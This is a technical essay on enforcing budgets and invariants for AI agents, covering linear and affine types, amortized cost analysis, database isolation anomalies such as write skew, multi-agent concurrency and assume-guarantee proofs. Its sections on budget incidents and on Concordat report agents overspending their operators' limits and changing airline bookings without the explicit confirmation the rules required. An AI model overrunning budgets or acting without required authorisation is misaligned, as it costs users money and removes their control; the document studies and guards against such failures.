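$$\frac{\Gamma_1 \vdash f : A \xrightarrow{\ \pi\ } B \qquad \Gamma_2 \vdash a : A}{\Gamma_1 + \pi\,\Gamma_2 \vdash f\,a : B}$$

Here $\pi$ is the number of times $f$ uses its argument, and $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ list the variables that $f$ and $a$ use, with their multiplicities. The total is what $f$ uses plus $\pi$ times what $a$ uses. Since $1 + 1 = \omega$, a variable that appears once in $f$ and once in $a$ becomes unrestricted, as it does in *Modular Inference of Linear Types for Multiplicity-Annotated Arrows* (2019).

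Suppose a variable $c$ holds a credit with multiplicity 1, and a program passes $\mathit{pay}(c)$ as both arguments to a function that runs two actions. The uses of $c$ add up to $\omega$, so the compiler rejects the program. It also rejects a program that passes $\mathit{pay}(c)$ to a general retry function, because that function may run its argument any number of times, which gives $c$ a usage of $\omega \cdot 1 = \omega$.

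These three multiplicities can be replaced by the elements of any *semiring*, roughly a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey the usual laws of arithmetic, apart from subtraction. *Linear Haskell* (2017) uses only 1 and $\omega$, but describes how to add others, such as "at most once". With the ordinary whole numbers, $1 + 1$ is 2, so a type can allow exactly two uses. The research language Granule offers a choice of semirings, including ranges such as "between one and three uses". *Unifying Linearity and Dependency Analyses* (2023) uses one calculus both to count uses and to track which outputs may depend on which inputs, the subject of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference.

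### A credit of 80

The account holds 100 and must keep 20, so the agent can spend 80. Let the type $\mathrm{Credit}(80)$ describe a value that permits spending up to 80, and give the payment of 60 this type:

$$\mathit{pay} : (n :^{0} \mathbb{N}) \to (c :^{1} \mathrm{Credit}(60 + n)) \to \mathrm{Receipt} \otimes \mathrm{Credit}(n)$$

The number $n$ is the amount left after the payment, and it has multiplicity 0 because only the types mention it. The credit $c$ has multiplicity 1, so the payment consumes it and returns a smaller one. Starting from $\mathrm{Credit}(80)$, the compiler solves $80 = 60 + n$ and gets $n = 20$. A second payment would need $20 = 60 + n$, which no whole number $n$ satisfies. The agent can't reuse the original credit either, because the first payment consumed it. The program with two payments therefore fails to type-check, and no money moves.

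With a balance of 200, the credit is 180, and the program can make three payments. Unlike a proof that relies on the exact balance, this one also tolerates payments by other agents, because an agent that holds a credit doesn't need to know the balance. Two agents can divide 180 into 60 and 120 and spend their shares in any order, because every step preserves the invariant

$$b \ \ge\ 20 + \text{the sum of all outstanding credits}$$

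A payment lowers both sides by the same amount, a deposit raises only the left, splitting a credit changes neither side, and discarding a credit lowers only the right. Since no credit is negative, the balance never falls below 20.

A certificate that only inspects the balance lacks this protection, because anyone can copy the fact that it was 100. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) lists the same flaw among known problems with x402, a web payment protocol. Concurrent requests can share one reading of the remaining allowance, taken without a lock.

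With credits, the difficulty moves to issuing them correctly. If the gatekeeper reads a balance of 100 twice and issues two credits of 80, the account is overdrawn even though each agent correctly spends its own credit once. The account can also be overdrawn if the bank collects a fee without consuming a credit. The program that issues credits must reserve the money as it issues them, and every operation that takes money out of the account must require a credit.

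### Types that carry a cost

In the example so far, the number of payments is known at compile time. When an agent pays every invoice in a list, the length of the list may be known only at run time. *Automatic amortized resource analysis*, which Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost began in 2003, handles this by attaching credit to the data. The type $L^{q}(\mathrm{Invoice})$ describes a list in which each invoice has $q$ units of credit.

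A program that pays 60 per invoice does nothing when the list is empty. Otherwise it takes the first invoice with its $q$ units, pays 60, and continues with the rest of the list, where each invoice still carries $q$. This works if $q \ge 60$. The compiler collects such inequalities for the whole program and passes them to a linear-programming solver, which finds the smallest solution, $q = 60$. A list of $n$ invoices therefore needs $60n$ units, and the account needs $20 + 60n$, as in Dijkstra's backward calculation.

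The program may use the list twice, but only if it divides the credit. If a second pass uses 1 unit per invoice, each invoice must start with 61 units, 60 for one pass and 1 for the other. The word "amortized" refers to saving credit from steps that need little for an occasional step that needs a lot. Jan Hoffmann, Klaus Aehlig and Hofmann later extended the method to resource use that depends on the product of two sizes, such as the number of suppliers times the number of months.

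Recent work has extended cost bounds to richer type systems and to AI agents. In *Resource-Bounded Martin-Löf Type Theory* (2026), each typing judgement includes a calculated cost bound and an overall budget, although no rule yet uses the budget to reject a program. *$\lambda_A$* (2026) models agents as programs made of model calls, tools and loops, and proves that a loop of at most $n$ steps costs no more than $n$ times its most expensive step. These bounds require a known maximum cost for each step before it runs, which a call to a language model doesn't provide.

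### Agents that overran their budgets

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents built on 21 open-source projects spent more than their operators intended. In one, a user reported losing about $2,150. Another 47 entries record missing budget controls, requests for such controls, and borderline cases. Retry loops were the most common mechanism, accounting for 27 of the 110 entries, and another 11 entries involved agents that delegated work to several others at once. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

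He searched for projects and reports that mentioned cost problems, so the catalogue shows that such failures recur but not how common they are. Two people labelled the entries independently. They agreed well on whether an entry was a bug, an acknowledged gap or a feature request, but only moderately on the mechanism, so the counts by mechanism are rough.

His remedy is a small Rust library in which a budget is an affine value. Spending from a budget consumes it and returns the remainder, and splitting it consumes it and returns two smaller budgets. A program that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after delegating it does not compile. The library checks the amount at run time rather than in the type, using an ordinary subtraction and rejecting any call that would exceed what is left. Ownership prevents code from bypassing this check by accident.

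To isolate the effect of ownership, Khan ran three agents at once under a spending cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The program estimated that each call would cost 31 units, but each actually cost 23.

| Program | Cap | Calls admitted | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
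| Affine budget, split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Affine budget, split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three agents checked the counter before any of them recorded its spending, as in the two payments of 60. Khan set the model's randomness to zero, which makes the runs nearly identical, so the result of 30 out of 30 demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it occurs. The lock works as well as the types if the programmer remembers it, and for a single agent a four-line Python counter did as well as the library. With the types, the version without a lock doesn't compile. The types also have a drawback, because splitting 60 units three ways gave each agent 20, too little for any call, although the whole budget would have covered one.

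### A price known only afterwards

A bank payment of 60 costs 60, but the price of a model call depends on how many tokens (pieces of text) the provider counts in the input and how many the model produces. Khan's library therefore reserves an upper estimate before each call and returns the difference afterwards. For the calls that ran, let $r_i$ be the amount reserved, $c_i$ the actual cost and $B_0$ the initial budget. Khan proves that

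$$\sum_i c_i \ \le\ \sum_i r_i \ \le\ B_0$$

The right-hand inequality follows from ownership and the checked subtraction, since every reservation comes out of a budget that exists only once. The left-hand one depends on the outside world. The proof as a whole assumes that:

- the estimate never falls below the number of input tokens the provider bills;
- every budget is small enough for the computer's arithmetic not to overflow;
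- the provider bills no more output tokens than the limit set for the call;
- the charge reported after a call is at least the amount billed;
- prices do not change during the session.

This is an assume-guarantee contract with the provider as the environment, and Khan reports that two of the assumptions fail in practice. Some models bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover, including OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's models when they use extended thinking, so he excludes them from the result. Providers also sometimes leave usage out of their reports. He simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported half the true cost, and 666 went over the cap, with a mean overshoot of 13.9%. When it reported a fifth of the cost, all 1,000 went over, with a mean overshoot of 137.9%. The sessions went over because the library refunded money that had already been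 spent. Without refunds, the bound no longer depends on truthful reports, but the unused part of each reservation is lost.

The cautious default estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Counting tokens with a tokenizer before each call reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. The proof covers an abstract model of the library, and Khan leaves open whether the compiled program behaves the same way.

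### Dividing a budget between agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with an incident from late 2025 in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. In the paper, an agent's contract covers its inputs, outputs, skills, resources, time limit, success criteria and reasons to stop. When an agent delegates work, the budgets $b_j$ of the agents below it must sum to no more than its own budget $B$. It can divide the budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or by negotiation. It typically holds back a reserve of 10 to 15%, and agents that finish under budget return the rest to a shared pool.

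These rules limit allocations, but the aim is to limit consumption $c_j$. Concluding that $\sum c_j \le B$ requires both $\sum b_j \le B$ and $c_j \le b_j$ for every agent. In 50 trials with three agents each, Ye and Tan found no violation of the rule for allocations, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. They acknowledge that a monitor that receives the token count after a call can stop only the next one. The three agents shared 100,000 tokens, so a reserve of 10 to 15% would hold at most 15,000. An overrun of 16,000 would use it up, and the other two agents would have to use less than their budgets to cover the rest.

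*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that also splits an agent's budget when the agent hands work to another, subtracting the second agent's share from the first's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with a credit of 80 could hand over $-100$ and keep 180. The two credits would still sum to 80, so a check on the total would not have caught the error. The agent could then make three payments of 60 from the account that holds 100, leaving a balance of $-80$. The invariant from the credit example would still hold, since $-80 \ge 20 - 100$, but it would no longer imply a balance of at least 20.

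Version 0.0.4 fixed the defect. *APEX* (2026), which describes a payment system for agents that buy access to online services, states explicitly that its spending limit assumes every accepted request costs zero or more. Khan's library stores budgets as unsigned integers, which cannot be negative. Concordat checks its budgets while the agent runs, and Sikaroudi leaves static types for budgets to future work.

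### Uses that nobody counts

Concordat's main purpose is to make agents follow a procedure. The programmer declares which tools are available at each stage, and Concordat gives the model only those. Sikaroudi tested it on simulated airline customers who, when first asked to confirm a change, told the agent to "just do it". The rules required an explicit yes, but a standard agent changed bookings without one in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with gpt-4.1. The Concordat agent never did, but this was guaranteed because the library and the experiment used the same test for a yes.

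In that experiment, the tools for changing bookings stayed available until the customer's next message, so the agent could have made several changes after a single confirmation. An affine permission would fix this only if each confirmation produced exactly one permission. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) addresses the case where a program asks for authorisation again after a lost connection. The program may then receive a second permission for a decision the user made once, with both permissions valid for one use. The proposed system keeps a lasting record for each pair of action and confirmation, and answers a repeated request with the existing record instead of granting another use.

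The amount can also be wrong. If an agent presents a signed checkout for $200 and separately states that the price is $1, a ledger that relies on the statement deducts $1 while $200 leaves the account. The service in *TrustBound* (2026) takes the amount only from the signed checkout and rejects the mismatch. No type system could detect this error from inside the program, because $1 is a valid amount.

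Budgets also suit only quantities that add up, such as money, tokens and tool calls. Time doesn't add up when agents work in parallel, so two agents that each take ten minutes finish in ten minutes. Adding the probabilities of separate failures gives an upper limit on the chance of any failure, which is often sufficient. Secrecy doesn't add up, because systems that leak nothing on their own can leak together. In McCullough's odd-and-even example, a budget that counted what each system leaked on its own would have recorded a total of zero.

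## Correct database transactions that break a joint rule, from 1995

Dividing a budget works if somebody can split the money before the agents start. Databases have to do without such a division, while serving many programs that read and change the same data. Their basic unit is the *transaction*, a group of reads and writes that either *commits*, making all its changes permanent, or *aborts*, leaving none of them. The usual example is a transfer between two accounts, which should change both balances or neither.

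A run of several transactions is *serializable* if it has the same result as running them one at a time in some order. Suppose each transaction, running alone, preserves the statement "the balance is at least 20". Running them one at a time in any order then preserves it too, because each transaction starts from the state the previous one left. A serializable run has the same result as one of these orders, so it also preserves the statement. The same argument works for every invariant, so the database can preserve invariants that nobody has written down.

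Enforcing this takes time, so databases also offer weaker *isolation levels*, which differ in how far simultaneous transactions can affect one another. At the level called *read committed*, a transaction sees only committed data, but if it reads a balance twice, the value may have changed. *Snapshot isolation* is stronger. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the database taken when the transaction began, together with its own changes. When the transaction tries to commit, the database aborts it if another transaction has meanwhile committed a change to any item that both wrote to.

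Snapshot isolation stops the two payments of 60 from both going through on an account that holds 100. Both write to the same balance, so the later one aborts, and when it runs again it reads 40.

### Two withdrawals of 90

Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, described a failure that snapshot isolation allows. Two accounts, $x$ and $y$, hold 50 each, and either may go negative as long as $x + y$ stays positive. Two transactions start at the same time, and both read 50 and 50. The first withdraws 90 from $y$, leaving $y = -40$, and the second withdraws 90 from $x$, leaving $x = -40$. In each transaction's snapshot, the total is still 10. Both commit, and the actual total is $-80$.

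Each transaction preserves the rule when it runs alone. In either serial order, the second transaction would have found a total of 10 and made no withdrawal. Berenson and colleagues called this anomaly *write skew*.

The check at commit misses the conflict because it compares only what the transactions wrote. One wrote $y$ and the other wrote $x$, but each had also read the value the other changed. Both withdrawals rely on $x + y > 90$, which is not stable, in Jones's sense, if another transaction can withdraw 90. The assertion stays true in the snapshot each transaction reads but becomes false in the database.

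Transactions can break a joint rule without changing existing data. In another of the paper's examples, the tasks in a project may not total more than 8 hours. Two transactions each find a total of 7 hours and add a 1-hour task, which brings the total to 9.

The SQL standard of 1992 listed three anomalies that its highest isolation level, "serializable", had to exclude. On a literal reading of their definitions, snapshot isolation excludes all three. Oracle's database offered snapshot isolation under the name "serializable", as did PostgreSQL until 2011.

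### Two read-write conflicts in a row

Database theory represents a run as a graph. An arrow from transaction $T$ to transaction $U$ means that $T$ has to come first in any equivalent serial order. The graph has this arrow if $U$ read something $T$ wrote, overwrote something $T$ wrote, or overwrote the version of something that $T$ had read. The last case is a *read-write conflict*. If the graph has no cycle, the run is serializable. In write skew, each transaction overwrote something the other had read, so the arrows between them form a cycle.

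Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues (2005), in *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable*, proved that under snapshot isolation every cycle contains two consecutive read-write conflicts. The proof needs only the times $s(T)$ and $c(T)$ at which a transaction starts and commits. If the arrow $T \to U$ is not a read-write conflict, then $T$ committed before $U$ began:

$$c(T) < s(U)$$

If it is a read-write conflict, $T$'s snapshot missed $U$'s change, which implies only that $s(T) < c(U)$.

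Take any cycle, let $W$ be the transaction in it that committed first, and let $U \to V \to W$ be the two arrows that lead to it. If $V \to W$ were not a read-write conflict, $V$ would have committed before $W$ began, which contradicts the choice of $W$. So $V \to W$ is a read-write conflict, and $s(V) < c(W)$. If $U \to V$ were not a read-write conflict, then $c(U) < s(V) < c(W)$, which also contradicts the choice of $W$. So $U \to V$ is a read-write conflict too. In write skew, $U$ and $W$ are the same transaction.

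A programmer can use this result before running anything, by working out which transactions in an application could conflict and looking for the pattern. Fekete and colleagues found that TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier, is always serializable under snapshot isolation. Where the pattern does occur, there are several repairs:

- Each transaction can also write to the account it only reads, without changing its value, so that the check at commit detects the overlap.
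- The database can store the total in a row of its own, which every withdrawal has to update.
- Each transaction can explicitly lock both accounts before reading them, so that the other has to wait.

All of these depend on the author of every withdrawal knowing about the joint rule. Locking task rows also can't enforce the 8-hour limit, because a transaction can't lock a task that doesn't exist yet. The transactions would have to lock the project instead.

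Cahill, Röhm and Fekete (2008), in *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases*, moved the test into the database. Their *serializable snapshot isolation* records what each transaction reads, using markers that never make another transaction wait. When a transaction has both an incoming and an outgoing read-write conflict, like $V$ above, the database aborts one of the transactions involved. It doesn't check whether the arrows form a cycle, which would take more work, so it sometimes aborts a harmless transaction.

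*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) describes the version that PostgreSQL adopted in 2011. It avoids some unnecessary aborts by also using the fact that $W$ must commit first. On a benchmark that simulates an auction website, it was about 3% slower than plain snapshot isolation. The older method, *two-phase locking*, ran at about half the speed. It makes transactions lock everything they read or write and hold the locks until they end.

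### Rules that need no coordination

Some invariants hold even if transactions never check on each other. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*, worked out which. Imagine two copies of a database that start from the same valid state and process different transactions without communicating. Each copy preserves the invariant $I$, and later the copies merge. The transactions are *invariant confluent* if the merged state is always valid too:

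$$I(D_1) \wedge I(D_2) \ \Rightarrow\ I(D_1 \sqcup D_2)$$

Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ are any states the two copies could reach, and $D_1 \sqcup D_2$ is the result of merging them. Bailis and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the copies to always answer without waiting for one another, converge afterwards and never break $I$.

Suppose an account holds 100 and must keep at least 20. Deposits are confluent, meaning that copies of the database can process them separately and still satisfy the rule when their changes are merged. Payments are not confluent. If two copies each process a payment of 60, each has a valid balance of 40, but merging the payments gives $-20$. In TPC-C, ten of the twelve consistency rules are confluent, and the other two require order numbers without gaps.

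With the credits from the previous section, payments need no further coordination, because it took place once, when somebody divided the money.

### What the levels permit in practice

Many AI agents keep a long-term memory in a database that several processes update at once. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) studies how such memories resolve contradictions, such as one record that a patient takes penicillin and a later one that she takes amoxicillin. A common strategy is to keep the record with more evidence. Suppose one process reads all the records and saves the best-supported one as the current answer, while another reads the same records and revises the confidence in one of them. They write to different rows, so snapshot isolation lets both commit, and the saved answer may no longer be the best-supported one.

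Wang tested four anomalies on PostgreSQL 17.10, whose "repeatable read" level is snapshot isolation. In the write skew test, two writers each read two competing records with equal support, and each writer promoted a different one.

| Anomaly | Read committed | Repeatable read | Serializable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost update: one write silently replaces another | Occurs | Prevented | Prevented |
| Read skew: a reader sees half of another's update | Occurs | Prevented | Prevented |
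| Write skew | Occurs | Occurs | Prevented |
| Phantom: two writers each add a row after the same count | Occurs | Occurs | Prevented |

With two transactions, every outcome was the same in all 30 runs. The experiment forced the transactions to overlap, so these results show what each isolation level permits but don't measure how often real agents collide. At the serializable level, PostgreSQL prevented the write skew by aborting one of the two writers. Aborts reduce throughput more as contention grows. When sixteen writers updated the same item, the two stronger levels aborted fifteen of them and committed about 3 transactions per second. Read committed reached about 45 per second, but its writers overwrote one another's work.

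### Minutes between the read and the write

Suppose other agents change a record at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that the record changes during a ten-millisecond transaction is about 0.002%. If an agent generates text for three minutes between reading the record and acting on it, the chance is 26%.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls the result *stale generation*. One agent reads a value, another agent writes a different value while the first is still generating, and the first then commits work based on the old value. If the first agent reads at time $r_1$ and commits at $w_1$, and the second commits at $w_2$, then

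$$r_1 < w_2 < w_1$$

In the paper's example, an agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books a flight for 14 June.

This run is serializable, because booking the flight first and changing the date afterwards would give the same result. It contains a single read-write conflict and no cycle, so a database at its strictest ordinary setting could allow it. Khan's stricter condition forbids even one such conflict when the agent with the old value commits last, which is closer to what the traveller wants.

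Khan defines three other anomalies. An agent may plan to use a tool that someone removes before the call, rely on work that is later aborted, or have its actions take effect in an order it did not intend. For each of the four anomalies, he wrote a program that searches a recorded run, and he used Verus, a verifier for Rust, to prove that the program reports exactly the runs that fit a formal pattern. For aborted work, the pattern is broader than the anomaly, so the program also flags some harmless runs.

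In 300 sessions with gpt-4o, stale generation occurred in 1% of those where a planner and an executor took turns, 35% of those where three agents passed a support ticket along, and 100% of those where an editor and a reviewer shared a document. Khan built these workloads to differ, and in the document workload both agents had to read the document before either wrote to it, which made stale generation certain. He also searched a public collection of 1,242 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks. His software could parse 600 of them, and none contained a stale generation, mostly because few had agents reading and rewriting shared data.

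Khan gave the agents from the flagged cases the fresh value to see whether their decisions would change. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the editor's in none of 100, so about 70% of the conflicts in the editor-and-reviewer workload did not affect the decision. The decision of the engineer who resolved the ticket changed in 18 of 33 cases.

### What prevention costs

Khan compared an unprotected system with two protected ones over 900 sessions. One protected system used locks, and the other used snapshots and, when an agent tried to commit, checked whether anything the agent had read had changed. Khan then repeated the comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

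Locks eliminated stale generation. It still occurred in 3% of the support-ticket sessions under the snapshot system, because that system checked only agents that wrote something. In those sessions, an agent read the ticket and passed its judgement to a colleague without writing to the shared store, while the ticket's author was revising the ticket. Checking every agent, including those that don't write, prevents this. A snapshot alone doesn't, since an agent can read a consistent snapshot and still commit after it has gone out of date.

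The snapshot system used about 8% more tokens on one workload and no measurable extra on the others. On the support-ticket workload, locking cost 62% more with gpt-4o and 124% more with Claude. These figures probably flatter both systems. In the editor-and-reviewer workload, each discarded the reviewer's work in every session, and a session that drops work instead of redoing it costs less. A separate experiment with gpt-4o-mini did count the repeated work. Over 155 sessions, the extra tokens came to

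$$0.1\% + 108\% \times \text{the share of attempts that aborted}$$

or roughly one additional generation per abort.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, found much higher overhead when the transaction was an agent's whole task. On ten workloads where agents competed for the same data, two-phase locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running one agent at a time. The agents held locks through minutes of generation and deadlocked 0.81 times per trial. *Optimistic concurrency control*, which lets transactions run freely, then discards and restarts any that read something out of date, was slower than running one agent at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of the trials.

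### Letting the model judge the conflict

Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live cluster of servers. Agent A had to restore the correct software image on every service running a faulty one. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service, with the same image as the original. A listed the services before the copy existed, and B read the image before A had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the cluster ended up with a trial copy of the faulty version, ready to receive live traffic.

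This has the structure of write skew. B added to the list A had read, and A overwrote the image B had read, but they never wrote to the same thing, so assigning each agent its own files or services to change, as some agent systems do, would not have prevented it.

CoAgent gives each agent a fixed rank when it starts, and the final result should match that of running the agents one at a time in that order. Changes take effect immediately. When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent, whose language model decides whether the change affects its plan. If B ranks after A, B learns of the repaired image and corrects one setting of its copy. If A ranks after B, A learns of the new copy and repairs the copy too.

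Notifications go only from lower to higher rank so that agents can't keep triggering each other. Suppose one agent has to set $x$ to half of $y$, and the other has to set $y$ to half of $x$. If each were notified of the other's changes, both would keep halving forever.

Compared with running the agents one at a time, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, with correctness within 5% and 1.15 times the tokens. Lyu and colleagues also sketch a proof that it gives serializable results, under three assumptions:

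1. Each agent succeeds when it runs alone.
2. Every action goes through a tool that declares what it reads and writes, and agents deal with notifications before doing anything else.
3. A notified agent correctly judges whether a change matters and repairs exactly the affected work.

The third assumption saves the most work, as the editor's 100 harmless conflicts suggest, but it depends on a language model's judgement. Notified agents using an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, misjudged the relevance of a change in 5% of trials. The proof's assumptions are false in those trials, so the proof does not apply to their results.

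### Checking each proposal against the current state

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, keeps the language model out of the decision. In his example, two agents share a $100,000 budget. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the records, so together they can spend $105,000.

In his architecture, Agentic Redux, agents can't change the shared state. They send proposals to a single component, which Sterling calls a meta-agent, although its check is ordinary code. This component sees the whole state, takes one proposal at a time, and carries it out only if the new state satisfies every declared invariant. Sterling proves that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach, whatever the language models output and in whatever order. It follows that write skew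 can't occur if the joint rule is among the invariants. An agent may spend an hour on a proposal and base it on old data, because the check uses the data as they are when the proposal arrives.

Sterling applies this to the billing of drug tests. A patient who has had no positive result for 90 days is entitled to three detailed tests in 90 days, but to only one in seven days after a relapse. If he has a detailed test on 23 March and a simpler test finds opioids on 26 March, the insurer won't pay for a second detailed test that day. A billing agent that still has the old entitlement on record would approve the second test.

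The guarantee covers only declared rules. In the cluster example, the meta-agent would reject the faulty copy only if a rule specified which images were permitted. Serializability would have prevented that outcome without such a rule, because neither serial order produces it. Sterling also leaves out whether the recorded state matches the outside world, and he allows a human supervisor to override the invariants.

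### Effects that nobody can undo

A database can abort a transaction safely because it hasn't yet released the changes or can restore the old values, but an agent may already have sent an email. CoAgent therefore requires most tools to have a way to undo their actions, and to save whatever the undo will need before they act. For example, a tool that deletes a database copies it first. Emails and payments can't be undone this way, so CoAgent blocks them until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. If two agents each tried to pay 60 from a balance of 100, the second would wait, find 40 left and not pay.

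Aborting one agent can also invalidate others that used its results. Khan's method records which earlier work each operation relied on, so that when it aborts an operation it also aborts everything that depended on it. He replayed 120 sessions in which a supervising agent had withdrawn a plan, and none ended with work that still relied on the withdrawn plan. But the method has to abort the dependent agents before they act on the outside world.

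Retries also differ, because a database transaction runs the same code again, whereas a language model may give a different answer. If a model gives one of two answers with probability $p$, two independent attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is half the time when $p = 0.5$. Wang's measured rates were close to this. His remedy is to save the first answer with the data and settings that produced it, so that a retry with the same inputs reuses it.

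The order in which the system makes and records a payment also matters. If it deducts 60 from the recorded budget before contacting the bank and then crashes, the records may show too little money left, and the agents spend less than they could. If it pays first and crashes before recording the payment, the next proposal passes a check that still counts the spent money.

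## Finding assumptions automatically, and whether decomposition saves work, from 1997

Most of the methods so far need someone to write down what each part assumes about the rest. Lamport, who had published composition theorems with Abadi, doubted that this was worth the trouble. In December 1997 he wrote *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, and in a later comment on that paper he called the whole approach "rather silly".

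### Lamport's case against

Lamport thinks that proving things about a system process by process is like calculating the load on a bridge by breaking the bridge into smaller bridges, whereas an engineer would break up the calculation. Every mathematical proof already splits into smaller steps, and the boundaries between processes are only one place to split it.

His example is a clock that displays hours and minutes. A single formula can describe the whole clock by giving its starting values and stating that every step is a legal hour step $N_h$ or a legal minute step $N_m$. Nothing outside the clock matters to this description, so it needs no assumptions. One can also describe the two displays separately and join the descriptions with "and":

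$$\Box[N_h \vee N_m] \ \equiv\ \Box[N_h] \wedge \Box[N_m]$$

The box means "at every step", and the brackets also allow steps that leave the variables in question unchanged. The two sides are equivalent, so a proof about one is a rearrangement of a proof about the other.

Separate proofs also need something extra. The hour should change only around the moment when the minutes pass from 59 to 0, and nobody can prove much about the hour display if the minutes may jump about arbitrarily. So suppose a detailed system $D_1 \wedge D_2$ has to implement an abstract one, $S_1 \wedge S_2$. The prover must invent an assumption $E_i$ for each part and use a rule such as

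$$\frac{S_1 \wedge S_2 \Rightarrow E_1 \qquad D_1 \wedge E_1 \Rightarrow S_1 \qquad S_1 \wedge S_2 \Rightarrow E_2 \qquad D_2 \wedge E_2 \Rightarrow S_2}{D_1 \wedge D_2 \Rightarrow S_1 \wedge S_2}$$

Like the earlier circular rules, this one is sound only under side conditions. The prover has to find the $E_i$, prove that they follow from the abstract system, and check the side conditions. Lamport argues that, in the best case, the remaining steps are exactly those of the direct proof.

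He also gives a rough law that the length of such a proof is proportional to the length of the detailed description times the length of the invariant. The invariant grows with the description, so the proof grows with the square of the description's length. He compares a 50-line description of a caching algorithm with a 1,900-line description of a protocol for a new computer. The second is 38 times as long, and he expects its proof to be about 1,500 times as long.

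Under the square law, splitting the code into ten parts of 190 lines would cut the proof work to a tenth, since each part's proof would be a hundredth as long, but only if each part's invariant can ignore the other nine parts. In that case, the direct proof can leave out the same facts.

### Where the argument stops

Lamport makes two exceptions. The first is a component that will be used in several systems. Its environment isn't known yet, so its specification has to state an assumption about it. In 1997 he thought that proofs about such components were unlikely to become a practical concern within 15 years, because engineers rarely specified even complete systems formally.

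The exception covers more cases than it appears to. Lamport counts the steps in one finished proof by someone who can see the whole system, so his count leaves out the proofs that contracts spare us from redoing when one team changes its part. A gatekeeper for an AI agent can't use a closed description if the agent hasn't yet chosen its later actions.

The second exception is automation. A model checker can easily handle extra steps, but the number of joint states can exhaust its memory. If the parts are small enough to check and the whole isn't, Lamport agrees that the benefit of decomposition is many times greater than the extra work. He and Robert Kurshan had verified a 64-bit multiplier with such a decomposition.

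Someone still has to supply the assumptions. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on building suitable abstract modules to stand in for the rest of the system.

### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, automated this step for finite-state components and safety properties. They use the non-circular rule, in which $M$ guarantees $P$ under an assumption $A$, and $N$ guarantees $A$ unconditionally. The ideal $A$ is the *weakest assumption* $A_w$, which allows exactly those sequences of shared actions that cannot lead $M$ to violate $P$. For every environment $E$,

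$$M \parallel E \ \models\ P \iff E \ \models\ A_w$$

It is the counterpart for traces of Dijkstra's weakest precondition.

In a small example, a component called Input accepts an item (*input*), passes it on (*send*) and waits for an acknowledgement (*ack*) before accepting another. A second component, Output, receives the item, delivers it (*output*) and then acknowledges it. The property is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. Checking Input alone requires an assumption about the order in which *send*, *output* and *ack* can happen.

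The search uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It reconstructs an unknown set of sequences as a finite automaton, using two kinds of query:

- Does this sequence belong to the set?
- Is this automaton the right one?

Here the model checker answers both kinds of question. For the first kind, it runs Input with an environment that performs exactly the given sequence and checks for a violation. The answer for *output* is no, because an item comes out before any has gone in. The answer for *send, ack* is also no, because Input can then accept a second item before the first has come out. The answer for *send, output* is yes.

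L* first proposes an automaton with one state, which allows everything except *output*. The model checker finds that Input can still violate the property under this assumption, by the trace *input, send, ack, input*. The assumption is too weak. L* uses the counterexample to compare sequences more finely, by also recording whether an *ack* could follow:

| Sequence so far | Allowed? | Allowed with *ack* added? |
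|---|---|---|
| (none) | Yes | Yes |
| *send* | Yes | No |
| *output* | No | No |
| *send, output* | Yes | Yes |

Sequences with the same answers count as the same state, so *send, output* leads back to the start. The new assumption has two states, idle and waiting, with *send* leading from idle to waiting and *output* leading back. It forbids *output* when idle and *ack* when waiting. Input satisfies the property under this assumption. The Output component always goes through *send, output, ack* in that order, so it satisfies the assumption, which completes the proof.

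Oddly, a second *send* while waiting also leads back to idle in the learned assumption. Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement, so no query could have exposed a problem there. Cobleigh and colleagues then replace Output with a version that can receive several sends before it delivers. This version can perform *send, send, output*, which the assumption forbids. The model checker replays that sequence with Input and finds no violation, so the assumption is now too strong. A violation would have meant a real bug in the combined system. After two more rounds, L* reaches the weakest assumption and the proof succeeds.

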